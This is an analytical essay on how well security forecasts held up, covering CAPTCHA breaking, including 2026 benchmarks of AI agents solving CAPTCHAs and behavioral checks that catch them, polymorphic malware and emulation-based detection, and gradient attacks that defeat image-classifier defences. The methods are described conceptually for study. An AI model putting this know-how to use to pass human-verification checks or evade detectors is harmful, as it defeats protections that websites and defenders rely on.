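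The remaining step, from 1 in 459 to 1 in 54,000, probably came from a limit on repeated guessing. In September 2007 three of the designers applied for a patent on such a limit, *Counteracting Random Guess Attacks Against Human Interactive Proofs With Token Buckets* (Elson, Howell and Douceur, 2009). A visitor who has failed too often must give two correct answers within five attempts. By their calculation, this cuts a random guesser's chance from 1 in 4,096 to about 1 in 3.4 million, or roughly 5 × (1/4,096)². The same calculation for a 60% classifier gives about 1 in 42,000. This is close to the published 1 in 54,000, and the designers may have used slightly different settings.

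The forecast failed within months. In March 2008 Philippe Golle, a researcher at the Palo Alto Research Center, announced a program that classified 82.7% of the photographs correctly. His paper *Machine Learning Attacks Against the Asirra CAPTCHA* put the program's chance of passing the whole test at 10.3%, compared with the designers' estimate of 0.2%.

| Correct on each photograph | Chance of getting all 12 right |
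|---|---|
| 50% (random guessing) | 0.02%, or 1 in 4,096 |
| 60% (the experts' limit) | 0.2%, or 1 in 459 |
| 82.7% (Golle, 2008) | about 10%, or 1 in 10 |
| 98.9% (winner of a 2013–14 contest) | about 88% |

The experts had underestimated accuracy on a single photograph by a factor of 1.38. The chance of passing the test is that accuracy raised to the twelfth power, so they had underestimated it by a factor of about 47 (1.38¹²). The limit on guessing made the error larger still, because it squares small probabilities of passing. Under the patent's example settings, Golle's program would pass on roughly 4% of its attempts, about 1,800 times as often as a classifier with 60% accuracy.

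The forecast was wrong even with the qualifier "barring a major advance", because Golle's program used support-vector machines, a standard technique at the time, to look for patterns of color and texture. The program probably did not solve a useful AI problem, so Asirra also counts against the win-win argument. Under the 2003 definition, a problem was hard if AI researchers agreed that it was, but in this case some of the relevant experts had agreed on a limit that existing methods could already beat.

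Golle advised against the designers' "partial credit" rule, which weakened Asirra considerably. But he thought that limits on guessing could make the test safe to use, and wrote that with suitable safeguards it offered "an appealing balance between usability and security". Four years later Bott (2012), in *finally a captcha that works for humans*, was still recommending it, though spammers have little reason to attack a test that few large sites use.

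The major advance came later, in a public contest to classify Asirra's photographs, organized by the company Kaggle and reported by BigDATAwire (2013) in October 2013. Pierre Sermanet won with 98.9% accuracy, using the kind of deep neural network that had transformed machine vision since 2012. Microsoft shut Asirra down in October 2014.

### The end of distorted text

Distorted-text CAPTCHAs lasted longer than laboratory results would suggest. In 2005, Kumar Chellapilla and colleagues at Microsoft tested people and neural networks on single distorted characters, and the networks did as well or better under nearly every common distortion. The researchers concluded that the remaining difficulty was segmentation, or finding where one character ends and the next begins, and expected CAPTCHAs based on it to hold up better.

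Microsoft designed its own CAPTCHA this way, aiming for programs to succeed no more than once in 10,000 attempts. In 2008 two researchers at Newcastle University separated its characters with a simple program and estimated that an attack would succeed more than 60% of the time, at least 6,000 times the target. Chellapilla's group was right about single characters and about the contest moving to separating them, but it was far too confident that its own scheme would resist attack.

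Segmentation still slowed attackers down, because they had to write a new program for each scheme. Aleksey Kolupaev, a programmer in Kiev who sold such programs to spammers and to companies testing their security, told the New York Times that he charged $100 to $5,000 depending on the puzzle. He also pointed out that customers needed little accuracy. A program that reads one picture in a hundred can try a hundred times.

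Google removed the need for separate programs while working on a different problem, reading house numbers in Street View photographs. In 2013 Ian Goodfellow and colleagues trained a neural network to read a whole number at once, without first splitting it into digits. The same approach read the hardest text in reCAPTCHA, Google's CAPTCHA service, with 99.8% accuracy. In April 2014 Google announced that "relying on distorted text alone isn't enough", but said reCAPTCHA was not broken because it also used other evidence about each visitor.

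That August, Elie Bursztein and colleagues published *The End is Nigh*, which described a single program that could attack many text CAPTCHAs without adjustment. The program solved 33% of reCAPTCHA's puzzles, 51% of CNN's and 5% of Yahoo's. They correctly predicted that combining segmentation and recognition would be "the next evolution of captcha solving".

Bursztein and two of his three co-authors had spent part of the previous year improving text CAPTCHAs for Google, although the title sounds like a forecast of how CAPTCHAs would fare in practice. In a paper on that work, they wrote with Jurafsky and others that CAPTCHAs were "generally effective at stopping abuse". They had tested combinations of features on more than 27,000 people to find versions that were easier to read, and Google deployed the result. The two papers are compatible because one is about whether a program can read the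 puzzle and the other is about whether websites that use puzzles suffer less abuse.

How long text CAPTCHAs survived therefore depends on what counts as their end. Ferrell (2026) said in a student seminar that they lasted about a decade, until 2014. If one program beating one well-known test is enough, they had ended before the 2003 paper appeared.

The win-win argument fits this case better than it fit Asirra, since the final break came with a real advance in AI. But Google made that advance to read street numbers. It is hard to find evidence for the stronger hope in the 2003 paper, that spammers would push AI forward by trying to pass the tests.

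### Paying people to pass

Hiring people to solve CAPTCHAs was cheaper for spammers than writing programs to do it. The proof in the 2003 paper covers only programs. A worker who solves a CAPTCHA for a spammer passes because they are human, so AI does not advance.

In the 2010 paper *Re: CAPTCHAs*, Marti Motoyama and colleagues, including several of the researchers who had infiltrated the Storm botnet to count spammers' sales, studied the trade in CAPTCHA solutions. They bought solutions from commercial services, which forwarded each puzzle to workers in low-wage countries and returned the answer within seconds. The services usually charged about $1 per thousand solutions, and the workers were paid as little as 50 cents per thousand.

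At that price, solving a CAPTCHA costs a tenth of a cent. Spammers in 2004 charged 0.005 cents to send a message, so a spammer would recover the cost of an email account's CAPTCHA after 20 messages. A CAPTCHA could still protect something worth less than a tenth of a cent per use, such as a comment on an obscure website or a single guess at a password.

Motoyama's group concluded that a CAPTCHA should be judged by comparing the price of a solution with the value of what it protects. On this view, CAPTCHAs had always worked by making abuse slightly more expensive, and programs that could solve them mattered mainly if they lowered the price. This explains why websites kept using CAPTCHAs that researchers had already broken. Because anyone could buy a thousand solutions for a dollar, forecasts about whether machines could pass were also partly irrelevant to the websites.

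CAPTCHAs also take up ordinary visitors' time. Von Ahn told the New York Times in 2007 that people were solving 60 million CAPTCHAs a day at about ten seconds each, which comes to nearly 170,000 hours a day. He had just started reCAPTCHA, which Google later bought, to use some of that time by having people read words from old books that scanning software could not decipher.

By 2023, programs could solve distorted-text CAPTCHAs faster and more accurately than people. Schneier, in *Bots Are Better than Humans at Solving CAPTCHAs*, drew attention to an experiment in which 1,400 people solved 14,000 CAPTCHAs. On distorted text, they took 9 to 15 seconds and were right 50% to 84% of the time, while published programs took less than a second and were right 99.8% of the time. The figures for programs came from earlier research on different puzzles, but the gap on text is too large for this to matter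 much.

### From puzzles to behavior

PayPal's security chief, Michael Barrett, predicted in the same 2007 article that a different technology would slowly replace CAPTCHAs. He gave no date, so his forecast can't be scored strictly, but he was right about the direction. He seems to have expected simple picture puzzles, which websites did adopt before they began to replace puzzles altogether.

In December 2014 Google introduced a version of reCAPTCHA in which most visitors only tick a box. The service checks evidence such as the visitor's browser, IP address and earlier activity, and shows a picture puzzle only if the visitor still seems suspicious. A later version, released in 2018, shows no puzzle and gives the website a score for each visitor. Mozilla's *Firefox's CAPTCHA Detection* reports that 59.5% of the checkbox challenges that Firefox users completed required no puzzle. Cloudflare's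 competing service, Turnstile, never shows a puzzle.

CAPTCHAs began to rely on evidence about the visitor as well as the answer, as email providers had done with the sender and the message. A program that recognizes every traffic light can still fail a CAPTCHA because its browser looks automated. *CAPTCHAs in the Agentic Era* (Salman and Bicakci, 2026) mentions an earlier solver that was nearly perfect on Google's pictures but did much worse when its designers stopped disguising it as an ordinary visitor.

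Behavioral scoring lacks the properties that made the CAPTCHA attractive in theory. The "P" stands for "public", and von Ahn and colleagues did not allow a test to depend on secret code. Behavioral scoring depends heavily on secrecy, since an evader who knew which signals mattered could try to imitate them. It also does not rest on a stated AI problem, so outsiders could not infer from any particular advance that it had stopped working. Companies rarely publish its error rates, so forecasts about it are hard to evaluate.

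Many websites have kept the puzzles anyway. Salman and Bicakci note that Google's 2014 version is still widely used, partly because site owners like to see an explicit check.

### AI agents in 2026

Earlier solvers worked on one kind of puzzle, but an AI agent, which looks at a screen and operates the mouse and keyboard, can attempt any kind. Salman and Bicakci cite a system from 2025 that solved 60.7% of puzzles across 26 families, for $2.40 per hundred. That is 24 times what Motoyama's group had paid for human solutions 15 years earlier. Agents could replace hired workers, but spammers had little reason to switch at that price.

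Three benchmarks from 2026 give different impressions of how well agents solve CAPTCHAs. For *HLL*, Song, Su and colleagues (2026) tested eight AI models on ten families of puzzles in June. The best, Claude Opus 4.6, solved 90.0% of the standard versions and 62% of harder ones. The researchers then also checked how the agent reached its answer, for instance whether it had dragged a piece plausibly across the screen. On the eight families where this was possible, the check lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score from 88.0% to 23.8%. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest with the check, at 45.0%.

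This supports the move toward checking behavior, at least against agents not trained to look human. Such a check would be less useful to a website if many people also failed it.

*CaptchaArena* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, September 2026) reported results on 4,000 puzzles of 20 types. Two people averaged 94.1%, and three commercial models scored between 49.4% and 69.2%. A much smaller open model scored 11.4% at first and 71.7% after the researchers trained it on similar puzzles.

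The small model's original failures came mostly from trouble submitting answers, not from misunderstanding pictures. It solved 56.6% of the puzzles in the four types that submit an answer automatically, and almost none in the 16 types where it had to press a button to submit. A low score may therefore reflect a minor flaw that evaders can remove with a little training.

*Next-Gen CAPTCHAs* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports the widest gap between people and agents, on 27 new families of puzzles designed to stop agents. Some require counting the holes in a shape, and others show an object that is visible only when it moves. People solved 98.8% of the puzzles, typically in about half a minute. The best agent, which used GPT-5.2 at its highest reasoning setting, solved 5.9% at a total cost of $3,122. Its scores suggest that it attempted only five puzzles from each family, which would mean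 it solved 8 out of 135 at about $23 per attempt.

### Will the newest gap last?

Liu and colleagues describe the difference as a "persistent" gap in how people and agents perceive, remember and act. They say that automated attacks will remain intractable and prohibitively expensive "regardless of the compute budget allocated". Elson and colleagues had at least made an exception for a major advance.

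The way they chose the puzzles is one reason for doubt. They tried each candidate family on a fairly strong model, Gemini 3 Flash, and kept the family only if the model solved fewer than 30% of a pilot set and people solved more than 90%. This is a sensible way to build a CAPTCHA, but it guarantees a large initial gap between people and models. The result shows that such puzzles existed when the researchers ran the tests, using models released by the end of 2025. It provides little evidence of how long the puzzles will stay hard, and all of those models now have successors.

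Liu and colleagues have some evidence that the gap is more than a product of selection. Giving Gemini 3 Flash much more time to reason raised its score only from 0.6% to 3.2%, and switching to other agent software left Claude Opus 4.5 below 5%. In one jigsaw puzzle, the agent looked at the right part of the screen but failed because it pressed "Submit" without dragging a piece. Training largely removed a similar fault in Zhang and colleagues' small model. Neither the reasoning-time experiment nor the software experiment tested an adaptive attack, such as an evader training a model on the puzzles.

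In May 2025, several members of the same team published an earlier collection of puzzles, on which people scored 93.3% and the best agent scored 40.0%. By the time they wrote *Next-Gen CAPTCHAs*, leading models were solving 80% to 90% of one of the harder types, a grid puzzle called Bingo, and all of an easier one. Asirra's forecast failed within months, and Microsoft's text scheme failed within about three years. A prediction that agents will solve most of the 27 new families within a few years fits this history much better than a prediction of a lasting gap.

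Their system could still work after agents learn its first puzzles, because computer programs generate nearly all of them and the designers can replace a family once agents learn it. Von Ahn and colleagues made the same point in 2003. A CAPTCHA has to work only for the minute a visitor takes to answer it, whereas a secret message may have to stay secret for years. A website can therefore stay ahead if its designers keep finding tasks that people do easily and current agents cannot, and change them faster than evaders can retrain.

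This claim is more modest than the claim that the gap is permanent, and it suggests a better measure. Each time designers screen a new batch of candidate puzzles, they could publish the share that people pass and the best available agents fail. If that share shrinks from year to year, designers are running out of puzzles, even if the puzzles they keep still show a gap of more than 90 points.

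## Malware detection

A computer virus is malware that copies itself into other programs, so anyone who runs an infected program spreads the virus. In November 1983, Fred Cohen wrote one in eight hours and tested it, with permission, on a shared computer. In all five trials, the virus gave him full control of the system within an hour, once in less than five minutes.

### Cohen's proof

Cohen (1987) proved in *Computer Viruses* that no program can separate viruses from all other programs without error. Suppose D is a perfect detector. An evader can write a program, P, that runs D on P itself, stops if D classifies P as a virus, and infects another program if D classifies P as harmless. In the first case P never infects anything, so it isn't a virus, and in the second case it is one. D is wrong about P either way, so a perfect detector cannot exist.

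The proof shows only that every detector makes at least one mistake. It does not limit the share of real viruses that a detector can catch, whereas a later theorem about AI-written text does limit accuracy. It also allows for detectors that make only one kind of error, since a detector that flags every program misses no viruses.

Cohen's expectations were mixed. He pointed out that for any virus, some detector can catch it, and for any detector, some virus can evade it. He thought the two sides might coexist, though the eventual result was unclear, and this describes the next four decades well. But he called isolation, in which users share nothing, the only provably safe policy. He warned that a virus with a delayed effect would probably stop most computer use for a significant period if it could spread around the world. He gave no date or probability for that spread, so the warning can't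 be scored.

*An Undetectable Computer Virus* (Chess and White, 2000) describes a virus that no program can detect without error, even after researchers have analyzed it completely. Each copy contains a subroutine and spreads only if the subroutine returns "false". When the virus spreads, it replaces the subroutine with a random program, which could be any detector. A detector that examines a version containing itself must be wrong, because that version spreads if the detector returns "false" (not a virus) and doesn't spread if it returns "true".

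Chess and White, who worked on viruses at IBM, nevertheless thought the proofs had little practical impact. Customers would not object if a scanner wrongly flagged one of these odd programs. Real scanners would already flag an enormous number of other harmless programs, but nobody has ever written them. A useful scanner has to catch the viruses that spread and flag very few of the harmless programs people have, and Chess and White saw no reason to think this impossible. But they thought the proofs justified dismissing any vendor who claimed to detect "all possible viruses known and unknown".

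### Michelangelo

The Michelangelo virus first turned up in New Zealand in early 1991. If someone started an infected computer on 6 March, the artist's birthday, the virus overwrote part of the hard disk. Forecasters therefore had an exact date for the damage, and several made numerical predictions in the weeks before 6 March 1992.

| Forecaster | Position | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| John McAfee | Head of an antivirus company | 5 million computers infected worldwide |
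| Tori Case | Product manager at a competitor | Up to 5 million computers affected |
| Klaus Brunnstein | Virus expert at Hamburg University | Half a million German computers would lose data, and 25% of American ones were infected |
| Charles Rutstein | Researcher at a computer security association | At most 10,000 computers infected worldwide |
| Steve White's group | Researchers at IBM | About as many disks lost as to ordinary hardware failures that day |

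Reporters who tried to track the damage found only a few thousand affected computers. According to Smith, in *The Little Virus That Didn't*, even that total included 2,400 that a newspaper had wrongly attributed to one college. *1992 Michelangelo*, a history by the antivirus company Dr Solomon's, puts the number at 5,000 to 10,000. McAfee later estimated 10,000, assuming that 5% of victims had called him. Rosenberger (1992), in *Michelangelo fiasco*, notes that AT&T lost data on two of its roughly 250,000 PCs. Brunnstein believed that a quarter of American computers were infected, a rate that would have put about 62,500 of AT&T's PCs at risk.

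McAfee and Case were wrong by a factor of at least 500 if their figures referred to damage. Rutstein was close, although more than 10,000 computers may have carried the virus before their owners removed it.

McAfee said afterwards that he had told reporters "50,000 to 5 million, take your pick". A colleague remembered the lower figure as 5,000, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *McAfee & Michelangelo*. The actual number fell outside the first range, and the second range was too wide to be useful. But four days before the deadline, McAfee had said on television that over a million systems were infected.

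He also attributed the low damage partly to precautions. Many people checked their computers, and Symantec, another antivirus company, said that more than 250,000 had obtained its free removal program. But precautions cannot explain why the people who searched found so little. *Computer Viruses* (White, Kephart and Chess, 1995) drew on records from several hundred thousand PCs, mostly in large companies, and reported that people rushing to check for Michelangelo found an older virus, Stoned, about three times as often.

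McAfee and Case had products to sell, but Brunnstein, an academic, gave the most extreme figures. Peter Tippett, who ran an antivirus company, told reporters that a person was more likely to spill coffee on the keyboard than to get the Michelangelo virus.

### Forecasts of exponential growth

Tippett was much more pessimistic about viruses in general. He thought every virus would multiply exponentially until it had infected about 20% of computers, and then spread more slowly. Tech Monitor reported his forecast that viruses would affect up to 8 million PCs "directly or indirectly" within two years, but the forecast is too vague to score.

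The claim about exponential growth was easier to check. Kephart and White, in *How Prevalent are Computer Viruses?*, recorded incidents in IBM's sample as they happened instead of relying on people's memories. When they fitted an exponential curve to the first three quarters of 1990, incidents seemed to be doubling every 4.7 months, close to what two industry surveys had found. At that rate, incidents would have increased ninefold by the last quarter of 1991, but they increased only 2.5-fold.

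The 1991 data alone gave a doubling time of 12 months. Kephart and White "confidently" predicted that the doubling time for 1992 would be noticeably longer. They appear to have been right, since by 1995 well-prepared organizations were still having only about one incident per quarter for every thousand PCs, a rate that had changed little for years. The IBM group attributed this to people exchanging software mostly within small circles, which slows a virus once it has infected the nearby machines.

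Some of the alarm came from misread statistics. The New York Times reported that 63% of 600,000 PC users had experienced a virus. The survey had counted organizations with at least one incident, so an organization with 10,000 PCs was included even if only one was infected. Kephart and White calculated that the problem reported to the public was roughly 1,000 times worse than the real one.

The IBM researchers also correctly predicted in 1994 that file viruses, which infect program files, would decline and that boot viruses, which infect the part of a disk that starts the computer, would increase. They reasoned that Windows often failed to start on a machine with a file virus, so the user had to deal with it, but usually ran normally with a boot virus. File viruses had once caused about half of all incidents, but by the second quarter of 1995 boot viruses caused nearly 90%.

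Although their employer, IBM, sold antivirus software, White and colleagues concluded that changes in computers had affected the worldwide spread of viruses more than such software had. They also wrote that "prophets of doom in this field have poor track records".

But monthly infections later rose from 10 per thousand PCs in 1996 to 91 in 2000, according to survey figures collected on a Stanford University website. These surveys counted infections differently from IBM, so their figures are not comparable with IBM's, but the increase within the surveys is large. White and colleagues had warned that networks could let viruses spread much faster, but did not say when. Their data refuted the claim that viruses were already spreading exponentially, but could not show that viruses would stay rare once people began to exchange files over the internet.

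### Signatures and polymorphic code

The first antivirus programs searched files for signatures, short sequences of bytes that appeared in every copy of a virus and, ideally, in nothing else. Virus writers responded by encrypting most of the virus with a different key in each copy, as Nachenberg (1997) explained in *Computer Virus—Antivirus Coevolution*. In his simplified example, moving each letter forward by one turns "VIRUS" into "WJSVT", and moving it by two gives "XKTWU", so a scanner looking for "VIRUS" finds neither.

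Each copy of an encrypted virus still needed an unencrypted routine to decrypt the rest, and that routine stayed the same. Antivirus companies used it as the signature. The routine was short, which made false positives more likely, so some scanners also tried to decrypt the rest of the virus and check that.

A polymorphic virus generates a new decryption routine for every copy. In early 1992 a virus writer known as Dark Avenger released the Mutation Engine, a kit that let other people make their viruses polymorphic.

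*Software Hard Sell* (Quittner, 1992) quoted McAfee that April as calling the kit "the next major nightmare" and described viruses that used it as virtually undetectable. Five weeks later, McAfee's company announced that its customers had "nothing to fear" from polymorphic viruses, according to *The Engine that Kills!* (Bishop, 1992). Both statements were good for sales, and they do not strictly contradict each other.

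The Christian Science Monitor's *New Computer Viruses* (1992) reported that many scanners could not find the first virus built with the Mutation Engine kit. But researchers at two companies had already learned to recognize the kit's own code. One of them, Alan Solomon, said, "The Mutation Engine is not a threat." The better companies' first detectors found 90% to 99% of copies, and later versions found all of them.

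Researchers expected a flood of viruses that used the Mutation Engine. But only a dozen or two appeared at first, because virus writers realized that a scanner able to detect one could easily detect the others. *MtE (Mutation Engine) Review* later counted 33 and noted that practically all antivirus products could detect them.

The Monitor also suggested that polymorphic viruses might make people rely more on checksumming, which looks for unexpected changes to files. Symantec's *Hunting for Metamorphic* reports that such general methods never became as popular as scanners. In December 1993, Virus Bulletin was still asking whether a new set of viruses, designed to evade McAfee's scanner, signalled "the beginning of the end for virus scanners". Scanning survived the change to polymorphic viruses, although some companies' products did not.

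### How emulation worked

Writing a separate detector for each complicated polymorphic virus could take an expert days or months. By 1997 several companies had a general method called generic decryption. The scanner runs a suspicious program inside a simulated computer, where it can do no damage. If the program contains a polymorphic virus, the virus decrypts itself there. The scanner regularly searches the simulated memory for signatures and finds the main part of the virus, which is the same in every copy.

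The method works because a virus, however it is disguised, has to decrypt itself before it can spread. Spammers had a similar problem, because they could change a message's wording more easily than they could hide its source.

Emulation is limited by how long a scanner can spend on each program. A scanner that ran every program for five minutes would catch almost all polymorphic viruses but would be too slow to use. One that gave up after 15 instructions would miss viruses that begin with instructions that do nothing. Nachenberg compared this difficulty to Alan Turing's proof that no program can always determine whether another program will ever stop. In practice, the impossibility meant that companies had to trade speed against missed viruses, and they could choose a balance they found tolerable.

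Nachenberg worked for Symantec, so he had reasons to be optimistic, but he claimed only that the current battle over polymorphic viruses was under control. He wrote that some viruses could evade emulation and that the wider war was far from won. He also wrote that a virus writer might spend weeks or months on an elaborate mutation engine, while a researcher with an emulator could add detection for it within minutes or hours. Symantec's later paper treats ordinary polymorphic viruses as a routine problem.

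### Pessimism in 2007 and 2014

Researchers then developed static analysis, which examines what a program's instructions would do without running them. In *Limits of Static Analysis for Malware Detection*, Moser, Kruegel and Kirda (2007) asked how well it would work against evaders who knew about it. They disguised the constants in a program so that an analyst could not tell which instruction would run next without solving a problem that is hard in the worst case. The disguised malware evaded advanced detectors, and they concluded that static analysis alone might no longer be enough.

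This held up as a technical prediction, and it was carefully worded. Antivirus companies kept using static analysis as one method among several. Later work also found that targeted shortcuts could usually defeat this general kind of disguise, even when theory suggested it was hard to undo. This is possible because a problem that is hard in the worst case can still be easy in most of the cases an evader's program produces.

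Shellcode is a short program that an attacker sends to take over another program. In 2007, Song, Locasto and colleagues argued in *On the Infeasibility of Modeling Polymorphic Shellcode* that polymorphic shellcode varied too much for signatures or statistical models to describe. They thought modeling normal traffic was more promising.

Another approach was emulation. *Generic Detection of Code Injection Attacks* describes Nemu, a system that runs incoming data as if it were a program and looks for behavior typical of shellcode, such as decrypting itself. It needs no signature for a particular attack. According to a presentation by Markatos, Nemu recorded about 1.2 million attacks on European research and educational networks between April 2007 and October 2008. That total doesn't measure how many attacks it missed, but it does show that a class of code can be detected by its behavior even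 when its appearance varies too much to describe.

In May 2014 Brian Dye, a senior vice president at Symantec, told the Wall Street Journal that antivirus "is dead". He estimated that it caught 45% of attacks and said the company no longer saw it as a way to make money. Symantec was about to start selling services for finding and responding to intruders who had already got in. Antivirus and related products still brought in more than 40% of its revenue.

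Taken literally, Dye's forecast was false, since antivirus software remains standard on Windows computers. Dye was right that companies would also buy tools that record what programs do and look for signs of an intruder. Vendors now often sell these tools with antivirus software.

### Why product tests and research disagree

AV-TEST and AV-Comparatives, two independent laboratories, regularly find that most leading antivirus products stop well over 95% of the malware in their tests, and the best often stop more than 99%. Academic research on malware classifiers, which learn from examples, makes detection look much less effective.

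*TESSERACT* (2019), by Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, found that many earlier papers had reported inflated F1 scores for classifiers that detect Android malware. The F1 score combines the share of malware that a detector catches with the share of apps it flags that are malware. A perfect score is 1, and some papers had reported scores as high as 0.99. The scores were inflated because researchers had trained their classifiers partly on apps newer than those in the test, or had used unrealistic proportions of malware. When Pendlebury and colleagues trained classifiers on apps from 2014 and tested them on apps from the next two years, performance fell sharply.

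The laboratories test complete products, which receive updates, look up files in online databases, block dangerous websites and watch what programs do, whereas *TESSERACT* tested classifiers that nobody had retrained. Its results are more like those for old spam filters on new email than those for a service whose engineers respond to each new trick.

Laboratory tests omit malware that nobody has noticed, because a laboratory can test only samples it has found and confirmed as malicious. EMBER2024, a collection of more than 3.2 million files for testing classifiers, partly addresses this by including a separate set of malicious files that antivirus products at first failed to detect. Classifiers do worse on those files, but because the researchers chose them for having evaded detection, the result cannot be used to estimate what share of all malware goes undetected.

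### Intrusions without malware

Some attackers log in with an employee's stolen password and install nothing. Others use administrative tools already on the computer, which is the kind of attack that the malicious-command detector with too many false alarms was meant to find. Both are examples of displacement. Dye's 45% was a share of attacks and the laboratories' 99% is a share of malware, so both could be roughly right.

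CrowdStrike, a security company, reported that 79% of the intrusion activity it detected in 2024 involved no malware, up from 40% in 2019. It sells products for finding this activity, and its customers may not be typical. The percentage can also rise without any increase in malware-free attacks. If 60 of 100 intrusions use malware, and better antivirus software stops 50 of those 60 before they count as intrusions, the malware-free share rises from 40% to 80% even though attackers have not changed their methods. The figure is good evidence that detecting malware does not stop all intrusions, but weaker evidence of how many attackers have switched away from malware.

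### Malware written by AI

In November 2025 Google described PROMPTFLUX, an experimental program designed to evade antivirus software by using a language model to rewrite its own code. This is polymorphism with the language model as a more flexible mutation engine. Rewriting changes the program's appearance, but the program must still steal files or contact its operator, so tools that monitor behavior can still look for those actions.

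In January 2026 the security company Check Point reported on VoidLink, sophisticated malware for Linux computers. Check Point concluded that one developer had probably built it with an AI system, which wrote most of the more than 80,000 lines of code, and had a working version within about a week. The report is evidence of how quickly someone can now write malware, but it includes no figure for how often detectors miss such malware.

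Nachenberg was optimistic in 1997 partly because virus writers needed weeks or months to produce something that researchers could handle in hours. AI reduces the work virus writers have to do, so antivirus companies can keep their advantage only if they automate their own work at least as quickly.

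## Adversarial examples

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one of several classes, such as "cat" or "truck". In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported that they could make accurate classifiers fail by changing a picture so slightly that people did not notice. A picture altered in this way is called an adversarial example.

An image classifier in a laboratory has only the pixels to work with, whereas spam filters and antivirus programs could also use evidence beyond an item's appearance. Nearly all the attackers are researchers who publish how much they allowed an image to change and how often they succeeded, so claims about defences are unusually easy to check.

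The most common test uses CIFAR-10, a collection of small color photographs in ten classes. Each photograph is 32 by 32 pixels with three color values per pixel, or 3,072 numbers between 0 and 255. Attackers may usually change each number by at most 8, a limit researchers write as 8/255, which is about 3% of the range. A classifier's robust accuracy is the share of test pictures it still labels correctly when an attacker may alter each one within the limit.

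### How an attack works

To train a neural network, a computer adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine its answers, to reduce the loss, a measure of how wrong those answers are. An attacker leaves the weights alone and adjusts the picture to increase the loss. For a picture x with the correct label y, the attacker looks for a change δ that solves this problem:

maximize L(x + δ, y), where δ changes no number by more than 8/255

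The standard method starts by calculating the gradient, which shows whether raising each of the 3,072 numbers would raise or lower the loss. The attacker moves every number a little in the direction that raises the loss, cuts any change that exceeds the limit back to it, and repeats. Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner used between 100 and 10,000 repetitions in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*.

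Small changes work because their effects add up across many numbers. Imagine a simple classifier that multiplies each of the 3,072 numbers by either 0.01 or −0.01 and sums the results. If an attacker moves every number by 8/255 in the most damaging direction, the total changes by 0.96. If the directions are random, the total typically changes by only about 0.02. Ian Goodfellow and colleagues argued in 2014 that real networks, though more complicated, behave enough like this for the same explanation to apply. It also explains why ordinary camera noise rarely has the same effect.

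### Adversarial training

The most direct defence is to train the network on adversarial examples. Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the average loss on the training pictures as small as possible. In 2017 Aleksander Madry and colleagues at MIT instead looked for weights that make the loss small after the worst change an attacker could make:

minimize over θ the average of [ the maximum over δ of L(x + δ, y; θ) ]

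The maximum inside the brackets is the attacker's problem, and the minimum outside is the defender's. The computer attacks the current network, adjusts the weights so that the network does better on the altered pictures, and then attacks the adjusted network, because the earlier altered pictures may no longer fool it.

Adversarial training with seven-step attacks takes roughly eight times as much computation as ordinary training. In Madry and colleagues' work on CIFAR-10, it also lowered accuracy on unaltered pictures from about 95% to 87%. The protection was only partial, with a reported robust accuracy of about 46%. Later attackers measured between 44% and 47%, so the claim has held up well.

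### What happened to the other defences

Designers who publish a robust accuracy are in effect making a technical prediction that no attack within the stated limit will do much better than their own. Many such predictions failed within a year or two.

Nicolas Papernot and colleagues proposed defensive distillation in 2015. They trained one network, then trained a second to reproduce the first one's probabilities instead of the labels. They reported that this cut attackers' success rate from 95% to 0.5%. In 2016 Carlini and Wagner raised the success rate to 100%. The second network's probabilities were so close to 0 or 1 that the calculated gradient was often zero, so earlier attacks couldn't use it to work out how to change the input. Carlini and Wagner avoided this problem by using the raw scores that the network computes before converting them into probabilities.

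Other researchers tried to detect altered pictures and reject them, which seemed easier than labelling them correctly. In 2017 Carlini and Wagner tested ten such detectors and evaded all of them. Some detectors looked for statistical differences between altered and natural pictures, and others were networks trained to tell the two apart. Carlini and Wagner usually looked for a change that would fool the classifier and the detector together. The hardest detector to evade switched off parts of the network at random and checked whether the answer stayed the same, so they had to make larger changes to the pictures.

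Athalye, Carlini and Wagner then examined nine defences from papers accepted to the 2018 ICLR machine learning conference. Each paper argued that its defence withstood attackers with full access to the network. Athalye and colleagues reported before the conference that they had defeated six of the defences completely and one partially.

All seven had the same weakness, which the attackers called obfuscated gradients. The defences made it hard to calculate a useful gradient, but the adversarial examples still existed. Some defences cleaned up each picture before classifying it, using a step that has no usable gradient. The attackers ran the cleaning step and the network as usual, but calculated the gradient as if the cleaning had changed nothing, since a cleaned picture looks much like the original. Other defences altered each picture at random, which made any single gradient misleading, so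 the attackers averaged the gradient over many random alterations.

The designers could have noticed the problem by testing an attack that may change a picture without limit. Such an attack should always succeed, because it can turn the picture into one of something else. If it fails, the attack is faulty, and a low success rate is weak evidence that the defence works. Athalye and colleagues list several checks of this kind.

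The two defences that survived, Madry's and one other, both used adversarial training. The other kept only 15% robust accuracy, even though the limit on perturbation size was half that used for Madry's, but its designers had not claimed much more than that.

According to Tramèr and colleagues, the share of new defences that designers had tested with adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. Yet their attacks defeated all thirteen defences they chose from leading conferences. Designers had often reused an attack that had beaten an earlier defence, without adapting it to their own. The successful attacks were simpler than those the designers had tried and needed no new techniques. In twelve cases the designers acknowledged that the attack worked, and in the thirteenth they did not reply.

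In one of these attacks, the attacker alters a picture of a cat until the network's internal measurements of it match those of a natural picture from another class, such as a truck. A detector that relies on those measurements then finds nothing unusual. Bowers expected spammers to beat filters in much the same way, by imitating ordinary mail.

| Attackers | Defences tested | Defences that held up |
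|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner, 2016 | 1 (defensive distillation) | 0 |
| Carlini and Wagner, 2017 | 10 detectors | 0 |
| Athalye and colleagues, 2018 | 9 | 2, both using adversarial training |
| Tramèr and colleagues, 2020 | 13 | 0 |

The total of 2 out of 33 probably understates how often defences hold, because attackers can choose defences that look weak. The 2018 group is the fairest sample, since it included every defence at one conference that met stated criteria. Tramèr and colleagues chose defences to illustrate different ideas, but they chose them before knowing the results and reported every result. Even the 2018 group's record of 2 out of 9 is poor for peer-reviewed claims and would have justified strong doubts about the next defence of this kind.

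Athalye's group left out two defences that came with mathematical proofs. A certified defence proves, for a particular picture, that no change within a set limit can alter the label, so no future attack within that limit can succeed on that picture. But the proof covers only the kind of change it specifies, and certified classifiers have generally been less accurate than the best adversarially trained ones.

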